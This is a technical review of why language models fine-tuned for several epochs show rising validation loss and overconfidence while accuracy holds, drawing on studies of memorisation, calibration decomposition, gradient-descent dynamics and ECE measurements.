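Howard and Whitaker asked readers for evidence against their hypothesis. *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (Liu and Ma, 2024) offers a rival explanation for training curves that drop at the start of each epoch and then creep up again. Liu and Ma trained small language models from scratch with Adam, a standard method for turning gradients into weight updates. The drops nearly vanished when the data stayed in the same order every epoch, and disappeared when each batch was a fresh random draw from the whole dataset. They attribute the drops to reshuffling, which puts some examples near the end of one epoch and again near the start of the next, so the model trains on them twice in quick succession. Adam's settings affect the size of the swing. They produced the same shape by minimising a simple quadratic function, and concluded that the pattern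 does not necessarily indicate overfitting.

So a drop in loss at an epoch boundary doesn't by itself prove memorisation. But this explanation doesn't fit the two-epoch run above, where the training loss fell sharply even though the order stayed the same. It also predicts a sawtooth, while the fine-tuning curves look more like a staircase, with the loss staying near its lower level throughout each epoch. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) also reports a staircase, with sharp drops in training loss at the start of each epoch, followed by rising validation loss.

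A more direct test is to train models with and without a given question and compare them. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*. Their setting was close to Howard and Whitaker's, with 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions using LoRA for one epoch. They trained 100 comparison models on random subsets of the questions. They called a question memorised if the gap between the final model's top two logits was at least 55 times more likely among models that had trained on the question than among models that had not. For Llama 2 on MMLU, 2.8% of the questions met this threshold.

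One exposure can therefore have a strong effect, but only on a small minority of questions. The threshold is strict, and many weaker effects could still add up to a visible drop in training loss.

Reciting a passage exactly is much harder than giving a higher probability to one of five letters. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted a 256-token passage once into the pre-training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. Even when its recall peaked, the 6.9-billion-parameter version could reproduce only about 12 tokens in a row when trained in batches of 128, and fewer with larger batches. Because exact recall is the harder task, this result limits the hypothesis without contradicting it.

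*Train Once, Answer All* (2025), another pre-training study, found that the loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, then slowly rose towards the loss of a model that had never seen it. Each of Whitaker's fine-tuning epochs took 625 steps (5,000 examples in batches of eight). If memorisation caused the drops in loss, a good part of the effect of seeing an example once must have lasted much longer than 25 steps.

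Two papers from 2026 suggest why results differ so much between settings. *TRAP* (2026) compared training on ordinary batches of 16 medical cases with training on one case at a time, using a full-sized update for each. Memorisation rose with the size of the update per example. This agrees with Howard and Whitaker's learning-rate experiments, and with a suggestion Whitaker had heard but not tested, that small batches make the steps more prominent. On long essays with only a few sensitive tokens in each, however, one large update caused little memorisation, and several epochs of ordinary batches caused more.

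Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tracked memorisation of long worked solutions by measuring how often the model's top prediction for the next token matched the training text. For Olmo3-7B, the match rate was 76% after one epoch, 84% after four, 92% after eight, 98% after 16 and 100% after 32. The longer runs used fewer examples to keep the number of updates constant, but the match rate depended mainly on the number of epochs, not the size of the dataset.

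The tests support the first part of the hypothesis, but in a weaker form than the title of the 2023 post suggests. Seeing a short-answer question once can change a model's predictions on it enough to be detectable an epoch later, especially with a high learning rate and small batches. Models need many passes to memorise long texts. None of these tests shows how memorising one question raises confidence on another.

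### Splitting loss into calibration and refinement

Rising loss by itself doesn't reveal whether a model has become worse at telling right options from wrong ones or has merely become too sure of itself. The Brier score's split into a calibration error and a remainder can separate the two, and it extends to every "proper" loss, meaning one on which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is also proper, so it splits in the same way:

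loss = calibration error + refinement error

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, define both parts by relabelling the model's probabilities, much as V-ECE does with confidences. The refinement error is the lowest loss that any relabelling could reach, and the calibration error is the amount it would save:

refinement error = min over g of loss(g(f))

calibration error = loss(f) − refinement error

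Here f stands for the model's probabilities and g for a rule that replaces them with other probabilities. This calibration error is measured in the same units as the loss, so it isn't the same number as ECE.

For the late checkpoint, the best relabelling replaces each group's confidence with its accuracy, so 99% becomes 83.3% and 75% becomes 50%. This lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.69. No relabelling can lower it further, because relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence. The best relabelling barely lowers the early checkpoint's loss.

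| Checkpoint | Loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Late | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

About four fifths of the increase in validation loss comes from worse calibration and one fifth from worse refinement. The worse refinement is consistent with the fall in AUROC from 0.79 to 0.59.

With real data, searching over every possible relabelling would fit the noise in the validation set. Berta and colleagues instead use temperature scaling, which fits only one number, and take the loss after refitting as their estimate of the refinement error. For the late checkpoint with four options, the best temperature is about 2.1 (the earlier figure of 2.9 assumed two options), which lowers the loss to the same 0.69.

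An evaluator can check why the loss is rising during fine-tuning by refitting the temperature on held-out answers at each checkpoint and recording the loss before and after. If the original loss rises but the refitted loss stays flat, the model's discrimination has not worsened, and the rise comes from the scale of its logits. If the refitted loss rises too, discrimination may have worsened, as in the example, or the model may be miscalibrated in a way that a single temperature can't correct, such as the letter preferences that classwise ECE can reveal.

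Accuracy is not a substitute for this test. Both checkpoints in the example have 80% accuracy, yet the refinement error rises.

Berta and colleagues tracked both errors while training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and found that the two reached their minimums at different epochs. The refinement error was lowest at a later epoch than the total loss, so the network was still getting better at telling categories apart after its validation loss had begun to rise. Neither error was at its minimum at the epoch with the lowest total loss.

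They also derived exact formulas for a linear classifier, which multiplies its inputs by a list of weights, on two classes that each follow a bell-shaped distribution. The refinement error and the error rate depend only on the direction of the weights. The calibration error also depends on their overall size, and it is zero at exactly one size for each direction that does better than chance. Training can end at a different size. Multiplying all the weights by one number is the same as changing the temperature, so in this model temperature scaling removes the calibration error completely without changing the refinement error. Real networks satisfy these assumptions only approximately.

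Language-model classifiers show similar curves. *Switchcraft* (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with 20 random seeds to choose which larger model should handle a request. Validation loss was lowest at epochs 4 and 5, while the F1 score, which depends only on whether each yes-or-no prediction falls on the correct side of 50%, improved slightly and levelled off over epochs 7 to 12. The paper attributes the divergence to calibration. That is plausible, but the same objection applies to F1 as to accuracy, and refitting the temperature would be a better check.

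### Long answers and the reference solution

So far, each question has had one true answer from a short list. When a model instead writes a program or works through a maths problem, evaluators compute loss from the probability it gives to each token of one reference solution. Accuracy usually depends only on whether the program works or the final answer is right, so loss can rise while accuracy holds if the model shifts probability to a different valid solution.

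Suppose a problem can be solved equally well with algebra or a diagram, and half the reference solutions in a test set start with each. A model that assigns each opening a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 at that point. If further training raises the probability of algebra to 99%, the loss is 0.01 when the reference uses algebra and 4.61 when it uses a diagram, for an average of 2.31. The loss has more than tripled, yet every final answer could still be correct. The model has become overconfident about which method the reference uses, but its confidence in wrong final answers may not have changed.

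In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model which has memorised its training solutions gives low probability to other valid ones, but can still reach the right answer in its own way. This would explain why perplexity rose while accuracy held in Llama 3.1 8B and other models they tested. Their clearest case is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems where any program that passes the tests counts as correct. From the second epoch to the tenth, the perplexity of the reference programs rose from 1.8 to 4.1, while the share of problems solved went from 47% to 51%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, perplexity rose far more steeply and accuracy stayed between 22% and 25%. This is weaker evidence, because guessing among the four options for each question would score about 25%.

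The same divergence appears when models learn to act as agents. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained a student model on a stronger model's demonstrations of answering questions with a search tool. Loss on unseen demonstrations was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, then rose in steps at the epoch boundaries. The student's success rate when it did its own searching always peaked at the third epoch or later. In one seven-epoch run, it rose from 45.4% after the first epoch to 52.1% after the sixth. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar gap in 8-billion-parameter models. Early stopping on validation loss would have ended training at around two epochs, but a judge's ratings of the models' outputs held or improved through eight.

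Accuracy can also improve through changes that barely affect loss on a reference solution. In experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, validation loss kept rising over repeated epochs while scores on competition maths and GPQA improved. But the models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer scores zero. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to stop and give an answer, which is a tiny part of a reference solution thousands of tokens long.

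Even on multiple-choice questions, loss can mislead if it is calculated from the full text of each option instead of from probabilities that add up to 100% across the options. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) examined standard language models during pre-training on repeated data. As validation loss rose, the gap between the loss on the true option and the average loss on the others kept widening. For illustration, suppose the loss on the true option rises from 2.0 to 2.5 and the loss on each of three others rises from 2.5 to 3.5. All four texts become less probable, but the true option's share of their total probability rises from 35% to 48%, so the loss calculated from that share falls.

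If the evaluator applies the temperature test to the tokens of a reference solution, it can't separate these cases from real overconfidence about answers. In the algebra example, a higher temperature would pull the 99% back towards 50% and remove the rise in loss, although no final answer had been wrong. The evaluator needs a score for the final answer, such as the agreement between sampled solutions. If agreement on wrong final answers rises between checkpoints while accuracy holds, the model is becoming more confident in its mistakes. If agreement stays the same and only the loss on the reference rises, the more likely cause is a preference for other solution routes.

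## Why does training keep raising confidence in wrong answers?

Once the model gets the training answers right, fine-tuning can easily lower the training loss further by enlarging the gaps between the model's logits. The same weights produce the logits on unseen questions, so confidence in wrong answers to those questions rises as a side effect, even though the model never trains on them.

### The gradient when the answer is already right

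On a training question, the label is the option marked as correct. Writing out the loss with the softmax function gives

loss = −z_label + ln[exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

and the derivative with respect to any logit z_j is

∂loss/∂z_j = p_j − 1[j is the label]

The bracket equals 1 for the labelled option and 0 for the others. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so it raises the labelled option's logit in proportion to 1 − p_label and lowers every other logit in proportion to that option's probability.

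In the silicon example, where the model gave 58% to the right answer, D, the derivatives are +0.13 for A, +0.21 for B, +0.08 for C and −0.42 for D. D already has the highest probability, so raising it can't improve accuracy on this question, but a step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would still raise it from 58% to 71%. At 99%, the upward push on D's logit would be 0.01, and at 99.99% it would be 0.0001. The push never reaches zero, because softmax gives an option a probability of exactly 1 only if its logit is infinitely far above the others.

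When a model gets every training answer right, multiplying all its logits by 1.1 lowers the loss on every training example. It also raises the model's confidence in its answer to every unseen question, right or wrong.

### Logarithmic growth on separable data

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how this growth proceeds in the simplest classifier. It has two options and a list of weights w. It multiplies the weights by the inputs x to get a score w·x, and gives the first option a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). The training data are linearly separable if some choice of weights gets every example right. For such data, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size leads, from any starting point, to

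w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where t is the number of steps. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label, which puts the boundary between the options as far as possible from the nearest examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The weights therefore grow without limit, but ever more slowly, while their direction settles on that of ŵ. Soudry and colleagues proved the same form for cross-entropy with more than two options.

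The score grows logarithmically because the gradient shrinks during training. After t steps, the nearest training examples have a score of about ln t, so each contributes a gradient of about e^(−ln t), or 1/t. Over t steps, these gradients add up to about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which grows like ln t.

Suppose an unseen example lies on the wrong side of the boundary by a margin of 0.5, meaning that ŵ gives it a score of 0.5 in favour of the wrong option. Ignoring the remainder, its score after t steps is 0.5 ln t, so the odds in favour of the wrong option are √t to 1. The last column shows an unseen example at the same distance on the correct side.

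| Step | Confidence in the wrong answer | Loss on the wrong answer | Loss on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.9% | 2.40 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 4.62 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.001 |

The predicted label never changes, and the loss on the right answer soon becomes too small to offset the rise. Soudry and colleagues proved that if ŵ misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss grows at least in proportion to ln t.

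They concluded that the loss rises because the weights grow, not because the model gets worse, and advised developers to watch validation error instead. This is sound advice for people who need only the predicted label, but the model at step 10,000 is worse for anyone who acts on its probabilities, although temperature scaling could correct most of the error.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

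Soudry and colleagues proved their theorem for linear classifiers with fixed inputs. They could extend it to the last layer of a deep network if the layers below it have stopped changing, and to a single trained layer under similar conditions. LoRA fine-tuning usually fits none of these cases. Ruan and colleagues, for example, trained added matrices throughout the attention and feed-forward layers and left the output layer unchanged. Llama models also rescale the last hidden vector before the output layer, so if that layer and the rescaling are frozen, the logits can't grow without limit. In practice this limit does little to prevent overconfidence, since language models routinely give easy tokens probabilities above 99.9%.

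Developers also usually fine-tune with Adam or AdamW, not plain gradient descent. When Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million epochs on a small artificial dataset, it reached zero training error but did not settle on ŵ's direction. The location of the boundary therefore depends on the optimiser, but training still pushes the weights to grow, because longer weights lower the training loss in any direction that separates the data. AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which can halt this growth at a finite size.

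The theorem describes what happens after very long training, but many fine-tuning runs last only a few hundred or a few thousand steps. The numbers in the table illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast for any particular run.

What carries over to deep networks is therefore a matter for experiment. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 4,000 epochs and tracked the norm (overall size) of its last layer's weights:

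| Epoch | Weight norm | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The weight norm doubled and the validation loss more than doubled, while the network made fewer mistakes.

Mukhoti and colleagues made the same measurement in their CIFAR-10 network and in three copies trained with focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that a network already gets right with high confidence. The network trained with cross-entropy started with the smallest last-layer weights of the four, but between epochs 150 and 250 its weights became the largest, which they call "weight magnification". Its calibration worsened over the same period. This timing is consistent with weight growth causing the miscalibration but doesn't establish that it did.

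*Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) provides better evidence because it tests an intervention. The method removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, which only scales them up or down. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, networks trained this way were as accurate as ordinary ones but had lower test loss and were less overconfident. Hedges also proved that, for a simplified version of the method and a certain class of networks, training stops where the loss could be lowered further only by raising confidence, not by improving the decision boundary.

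In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) looked at logits instead of weights. They define an example's margin as the true option's logit minus the highest other logit, so the margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, an optimiser called Muon, which evens out the size of the update across directions, produced unusually large margins on the training images. ECE fell almost to zero on those images, but the network was severely overconfident on the test images. They attribute this to cross-entropy, which keeps pushing up the training margins but does not act on the test images that the network gets wrong.

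They also proved an upper limit on calibration error for a classifier with K options:

ECE ≤ (K − 1) × average of e^(−margin)

(Strictly, the margin here is the lowest one that small changes to the input can produce.) As the training margins grow, this limit falls towards zero, and so does the training ECE. On test data, one answer with a margin of −5 adds e⁵, or 148, to the sum, so if even 1% of answers are that bad, the limit is above 100 points and no longer constrains the ECE. The theorem thus explains why calibration becomes so good on the training set, but it only allows for bad calibration on other data without predicting it.

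All of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Ruan and colleagues provide indirect evidence for language models. They compared a normally fine-tuned model with one that had trained for too long, and found that largely the same tokens had high perplexity in both, but that their perplexity was far higher in the overtrained model. Larger logits would produce this pattern, whereas a model that had lost knowledge should also have high perplexity on tokens that the normally fine-tuned model predicted well.

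### Why a few epochs can be enough

Soudry and colleagues' network still got a few training images wrong after 400 epochs, but language models can fit a fine-tuning dataset in a handful of epochs. This is partly because they have so much capacity. In Ruan and colleagues' LoRA runs on Llama 3.1 8B, the added matrices have roughly 113 million trainable parameters for at most 100,000 training examples. Pre-training also means the model often gives the right answer a good probability before fine-tuning starts. In a multiple-choice dataset, the model has to learn only one token per example.

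If overconfidence comes from fitting the training data, it should depend more on how much the model has memorised than on the number of epochs. Ruan and colleagues' results support this. At their lowest learning rate, the model still solved fewer than 70% of the training problems after ten epochs, and test perplexity stayed fairly low. At ten times that rate, perplexity was also modest after ten epochs, but it reached 16 in a 20-epoch run, with test accuracy still above 70%. At high learning rates, perplexity rose sharply well within ten epochs.

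Other changes that made fitting easier had a similar effect. With full fine-tuning, test perplexity started to rise around the third epoch, sooner than with LoRA, and adding more trainable matrices to LoRA also raised it. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the larger ones started with lower test perplexity, but it then rose faster.

Overconfidence may also begin before a model has memorised all its training data. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier proofs that the standard logistic classifier is overconfident in high dimensions, and that a suitable penalty on large weights greatly reduces the problem. The paper also reports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration in its own model, a simplified two-layer network that can be solved exactly.

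### How one training answer changes other answers

A reader of Whitaker's 2023 post had asked why near-certainty on memorised questions should affect new ones at all. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for the effect of one training step on example u on the model's answer to another question o:

change in log-probabilities on o ≈ −(learning rate) × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

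G(u) is the gradient given above, p_j − 1[j is the label], for the training example u. K(o, u) measures how strongly a weight change that moves the logits on u also moves the logits on o. It is large when the model processes the two inputs similarly. A(o) converts the change in logits on o into a change in log-probabilities, keeping the total probability at 100%.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a network that reads handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 raises the probability of "4" on other images of a 4, but also on images of a 9, because the two digits look alike. Similarly, a language model trained to answer "oxide" to the silicon question could become more likely to answer "oxide" when asked about lead, whose main ore is a sulfide.

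This explains how particular wrong answers gain probability. For confidence to rise in general, something broader must transfer from the training questions to unseen ones, perhaps the step at which the network turns a slight preference for one option into a gap between logits. The preferred option soon becomes the right one on nearly every training question, so strengthening that step lowers the loss. On unseen questions, the same change widens the gap for whichever option the network prefers, even if it is wrong. This is a natural reading of the formula, but Ren and Sutherland did not test it.

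When the gradient raises the labelled token's logit, it also lowers the logit of every other token in the vocabulary, including good alternatives. Ruan and colleagues use this to explain why the perplexity of valid solutions rises. They describe the suppression as uniform, but by their own formula it is proportional to each token's probability, so the most plausible alternatives are pushed down the most. In the earlier example of two equally good openings, a training solution that starts with algebra lowers the logit for diagram by as much as it raises the logit for algebra. With enough similar problems solved each way, these pushes would balance out near 50%. But once the model can recognise individual problems, it can become nearly certain of the recorded opening for each.

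Ren and Sutherland tracked both halves during fine-tuning. They trained six small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 examples from each of two datasets of human-style requests and responses. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the models assigned to various responses to 500 of the training questions.

| Response to a training question | Log-probability over several epochs |
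|---|---|
| The response in the training data | Rises throughout |
| Rephrasings of it, and a less preferred response | Rise slightly, then fall |
| The same words in random order | Falls throughout |
| The training response to a different question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |

The rephrasings become more probable at first because they resemble the training response. As that response becomes more probable, its gradient shrinks and raises the probability of the rephrasings less. Eventually this increase is smaller than the decrease that training applies to all alternatives, and the rephrasings become less probable. Random word strings resemble nothing in the data, so their probability only falls.

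The last row matters most here because a response that belongs to another question is usually a wrong answer, and fine-tuning kept making it more probable. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why some fine-tuned models hallucinate facts or phrases from unrelated training examples. However, the log-probability of a whole response isn't the same as confidence in a final answer, and a response can become much more probable without becoming the model's answer. The experiment shows that learning a response to one question can make it more probable for another, but it doesn't measure calibration.

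(The paper also describes a "squeezing effect", in which probability collapses onto the model's top choice. It occurs when training explicitly pushes a particular response down, as some preference training does, so it doesn't explain ordinary fine-tuning.)

### Shouldn't a proper loss lead to honest probabilities?

Fine-tuning produces overconfidence because it minimises the average cross-entropy over a particular sample of questions. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, but it is guaranteed to reward honest probabilities only when averaged over the whole population of questions.

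Suppose a model can't tell a certain group of two-option questions apart, and the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. If it always gives A 70%, its average loss is 0.61. If it always gives A 99%, the loss is 1.39, so training pushes it towards 70%. But if it trains on 100 of these questions until it recognises each one, it can give 99% to A on 70 of them and 99% to B on the other 30, for a loss of 0.01. Each training label is "one-hot", meaning that it puts all the probability on one option, so once the model has memorised the questions, training no longer pushes it towards 70%. If the model carries that certainty over to new questions of the same kind and gives A 99%, its loss on them is 1.39.

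Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, measured this difference between sample and population. They trained a small vision transformer to tell cars from trucks, using the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs. Early in training, ECE was below 5 points on both training and test images, even though the test error was above 20%. Later, training ECE fell to zero and test ECE rose close to the test error. When they trained the same kind of network on new images in every epoch, test ECE stayed at or below about 5 points.

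Carrell and colleagues report that, across several architectures, the gap between test and training ECE was never larger than the gap between test and training error, though they present this as an empirical regularity with exceptions. The pattern is consistent with a simple limit. If training continued forever, confidence would approach 100% on every answer, and ECE would approach the error rate. The late checkpoint in the worked example has 80% accuracy, so its limit is 20 points, and its ECE has already reached 16.6.

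*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained with a proper loss is close to calibrated if and only if no simple remapping of its probabilities would lower its loss on the population by much. This condition is much weaker than requiring the model to find the true probabilities. A large network trained on plentiful data may meet it without special effort, since it could learn a simple remapping itself.

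However, even unlimited data doesn't guarantee good calibration. In one of their examples, the inputs for the first class are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and those for the second from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 50% in the overlap and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three levels, so it is badly calibrated even at its lowest possible loss.

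Błasiok and colleagues attribute miscalibration in large networks mainly to the gap between training loss and test loss. Older image classifiers memorised small datasets, so their low training loss was little guide to whether a simple adjustment of their confidences would help on new images. Language models that see most of their data once have nearly the same loss on both, and tend to be well calibrated. Fine-tuning a language model for several epochs on a few thousand examples puts it in the same position as the older image classifiers. A fitted temperature is one such simple adjustment, so it can reveal the resulting miscalibration.

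*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument precise for logistic regression. It assumes that the labels are random, with probabilities that the classifier could represent exactly, so no boundary can separate the whole population. But if the classifier has more parameters than training examples, some boundary separates the sample perfectly, and the weights grow as Soudry and colleagues described. If training stops at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample gets larger. If training runs to convergence, the population loss is unbounded and the calibration error persists. The right moment depends on the true weights, which developers don't know, so the theorem proves that a good stopping point exists but doesn't show how to find it.

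*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) reports a small-scale counterpart in a two-layer network trained on 200 examples, where the gap between training and test loss widened with more gradient steps.

In Wu and colleagues' simulation, with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, both the loss and the error rate rose once the classifier began to fit every label. They proved that for a broad class of such problems, a classifier that fits all its training labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, whereas one that stops in time needs only polynomially many. In Soudry and colleagues' earlier work on separable data, an image network's error rate kept falling, probably because the labels in CIFAR-10 are mostly clean, while those in the simulation are random by design. If the same holds for language models, accuracy is more likely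 to survive extra epochs when the training answers are reliable than when many of them are wrong or arbitrary.

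## What do measurements over the course of fine-tuning show?

On multiple-choice questions, language models become overconfident during fine-tuning much as the theory predicts. ECE reaches a low point early in the run and then rises, while accuracy barely changes. There is less evidence for longer answers, and it mostly concerns loss. However, fine-tuning can also lower ECE, and it often makes a model's confidence better at ranking its answers.

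### BERT-type models, 2020 to 2022

The first measurements came from BERT and related models, small language models that developers fine-tuned as classifiers. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, detecting paraphrases, and commonsense reasoning. Both models were well calibrated on test data from the same source as their training data, and less well calibrated on data from other sources. These results were reassuring after those on image classifiers, but they came from finished models, so they don't show how calibration changed during fine-tuning.

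Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tracked calibration during training in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*. They varied six conditions, including the number of training steps, the amount of data and the number of trainable parameters. The models' confidence kept rising whether their predictions were right or wrong, and the researchers concluded that these models do not learn to become calibrated as they train.

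The two findings are compatible. A model whose confidence rises steadily can still be well calibrated when training stops, especially if its accuracy has also been rising.

### Multiple-choice questions: an early minimum, then a rise

The most direct evidence on larger models comes from Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026). In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, they measured ECE repeatedly while fine-tuning Llama3-8B with LoRA on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that simple retrieval and word-matching programs get wrong. They took confidence from the probabilities of the option letters and calculated ECE with 20 bins. ECE on the validation questions reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

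The validation set has only 299 questions, so the exact position of the minimum is uncertain. The results at the end of training are more reliable because they come from 1,172 test questions and are averaged over three random seeds. The finished model had an ECE of 17.2 points and an accuracy of 81.3%.

For two models, Xie and colleagues also give early and late figures on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions:

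| Model | Accuracy, early | Accuracy, late | ECE, early | ECE, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 93.4% | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 95.3% | 96.7% | 2.4 points | 3.1 points |

With 1,000 questions in the evaluation set, Llama's rise of 3.5 points is too big to attribute to chance, but Qwen's rise of 0.8 points could easily be noise. Fine-tuning seems to have done Qwen little harm, judging by ECE alone.

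When does the rise begin? Xie and colleagues built a remedy that keeps an early copy of the model as a reference during the rest of training, and their choice of copy gives a hint. For the language models, they used either the pre-trained model itself or a copy from 5 to 15 updates into the run. With 1,119 training questions in ARC-Challenge, 15 updates end within the first epoch unless each batch holds at least 75 questions. The copy that works best as a reference isn't necessarily the best-calibrated one, but the choice fits a curve that turns upwards almost at once. (The paper gives no epoch count for these runs, so nobody can line the curve up with other studies epoch by epoch.)

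Their image networks took longer. For networks that started from random weights, the reference copy for the CIFAR photographs came from epoch 60 of 200. For a vision transformer already trained on a large photo collection, it came from epoch 5. The learning rates also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it agrees with the earlier argument that a pre-trained model needs little time to fit new data.

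### Confidence close to 100%

The finished models in Xie and colleagues' experiments come close to the limit where every answer has 100% confidence and ECE equals the error rate. Here are their ECEs in percentage points, with the error rate in brackets:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 17.2 (18.7%) | 6.5 (7.2%) | 6.4 (6.6%) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 17.4 (18.5%) | 6.8 (7.2%) | 5.8 (6.0%) |
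| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.1 (8.5%) | 2.4 (2.7%) | 3.6 (3.7%) |

In all nine cases, ECE is roughly 90% to 98% of the error rate. If the models are overconfident at every confidence level, adding ECE to accuracy gives their average confidence, which would be between 98.6% and 99.9%. On ARC-Challenge, Llama3-8B was almost certain of its answers on average but got nearly one in five wrong.

Qwen's ECE is lower because Qwen makes fewer mistakes, not because it is more cautious. Its average confidence is slightly higher than that of either Llama model on all three test sets.

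On SciQ, the same arithmetic shows that average confidence rose to nearly 100% in both models, even though ECE rose by 3.5 points in one and by less than 1 point in the other. ECE has little room to rise when a model is right 97% of the time. Average confidence can never differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so Qwen's average confidence was at most 97.7% at the early checkpoint. By the late checkpoint it was about 99.8%, again assuming overconfidence throughout. Llama's figures are at most 95.8% and about 99.7%.

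This near-certainty also appears on datasets that the model never trained on. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, and tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. It got 72.1% right with an ECE of 25.4 points, so its average confidence was about 97.5%. On ARC-Challenge, the same model had an ECE of 18.3 points, only about 1 point higher than that of a model trained on ARC-Challenge itself. These results fit the earlier idea that near-certainty on training questions carries over to unseen ones, but Xie and colleagues don't report the model's ECE on these datasets before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the overconfidence came from the training.

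Another experiment suggests that the gap in confidence between easy and hard cases narrows during training. Xie and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups, according to whether a version of an image network saved early in training was certain or uncertain about them. Confidence on the first group stayed high throughout training, while confidence on the second rose until it was close to that of the first. Plots of the two language models on SciQ show a similar loss of low-confidence questions, but it isn't clear from them whether the remaining differences in confidence still indicate which answers are wrong.

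### Worked solutions in mathematics

For answers that run to many tokens, the best-known ECE figures come from two checkpoints of a single run. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 100,000 problems with worked solutions from a collection called MetaMathQA. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Measure on GSM8K | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
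| ECE | 14.5 points | 20.4 points |

The perplexity of the reference solutions was about 4.5 times as high at epoch 10. GSM8K has more than 1,000 test problems, so the rise of 5.9 points in ECE is unlikely to be due to chance. By epoch 10, the model gave most of its solutions a confidence above 90%.

Ruan and colleagues measured confidence by sampling a solution to each problem and averaging the probabilities of all its tokens. Most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict from the ones before. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, and the model gives 95 of them a probability of 99% and the other five, which determine how the solution proceeds, a probability of 50%. The average is 96.6%, which hides the model's uncertainty about those five tokens. The score is therefore high from the start for almost any fluent solution, and some of the 14.5 points at epoch 3 probably result from measuring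 confidence this way.

The score can also rise because the model's wording has become more uniform. A model that always phrases its solutions the same way gives their tokens higher probabilities, whether or not it has become more certain of the final number. In this run, a measure of variety in the sampled solutions, based on how many different word sequences they contain, fell from 47.7 to 37.7 between the two checkpoints.

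Another result from the same checkpoints suggests that more than the wording changed. When Ruan and colleagues sampled three or more solutions to each problem, the epoch-10 model was less likely than the earlier model to produce at least one correct answer, even though its accuracy on a single attempt was no worse. Its mistakes must therefore have become more concentrated, so that it failed on every attempt at some problems that the earlier model would sometimes have solved. This is what one would expect if the model had become more confident in its wrong answers, though it doesn't prove that the repeated failures all gave the same wrong number.

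### Loss and accuracy on other tasks

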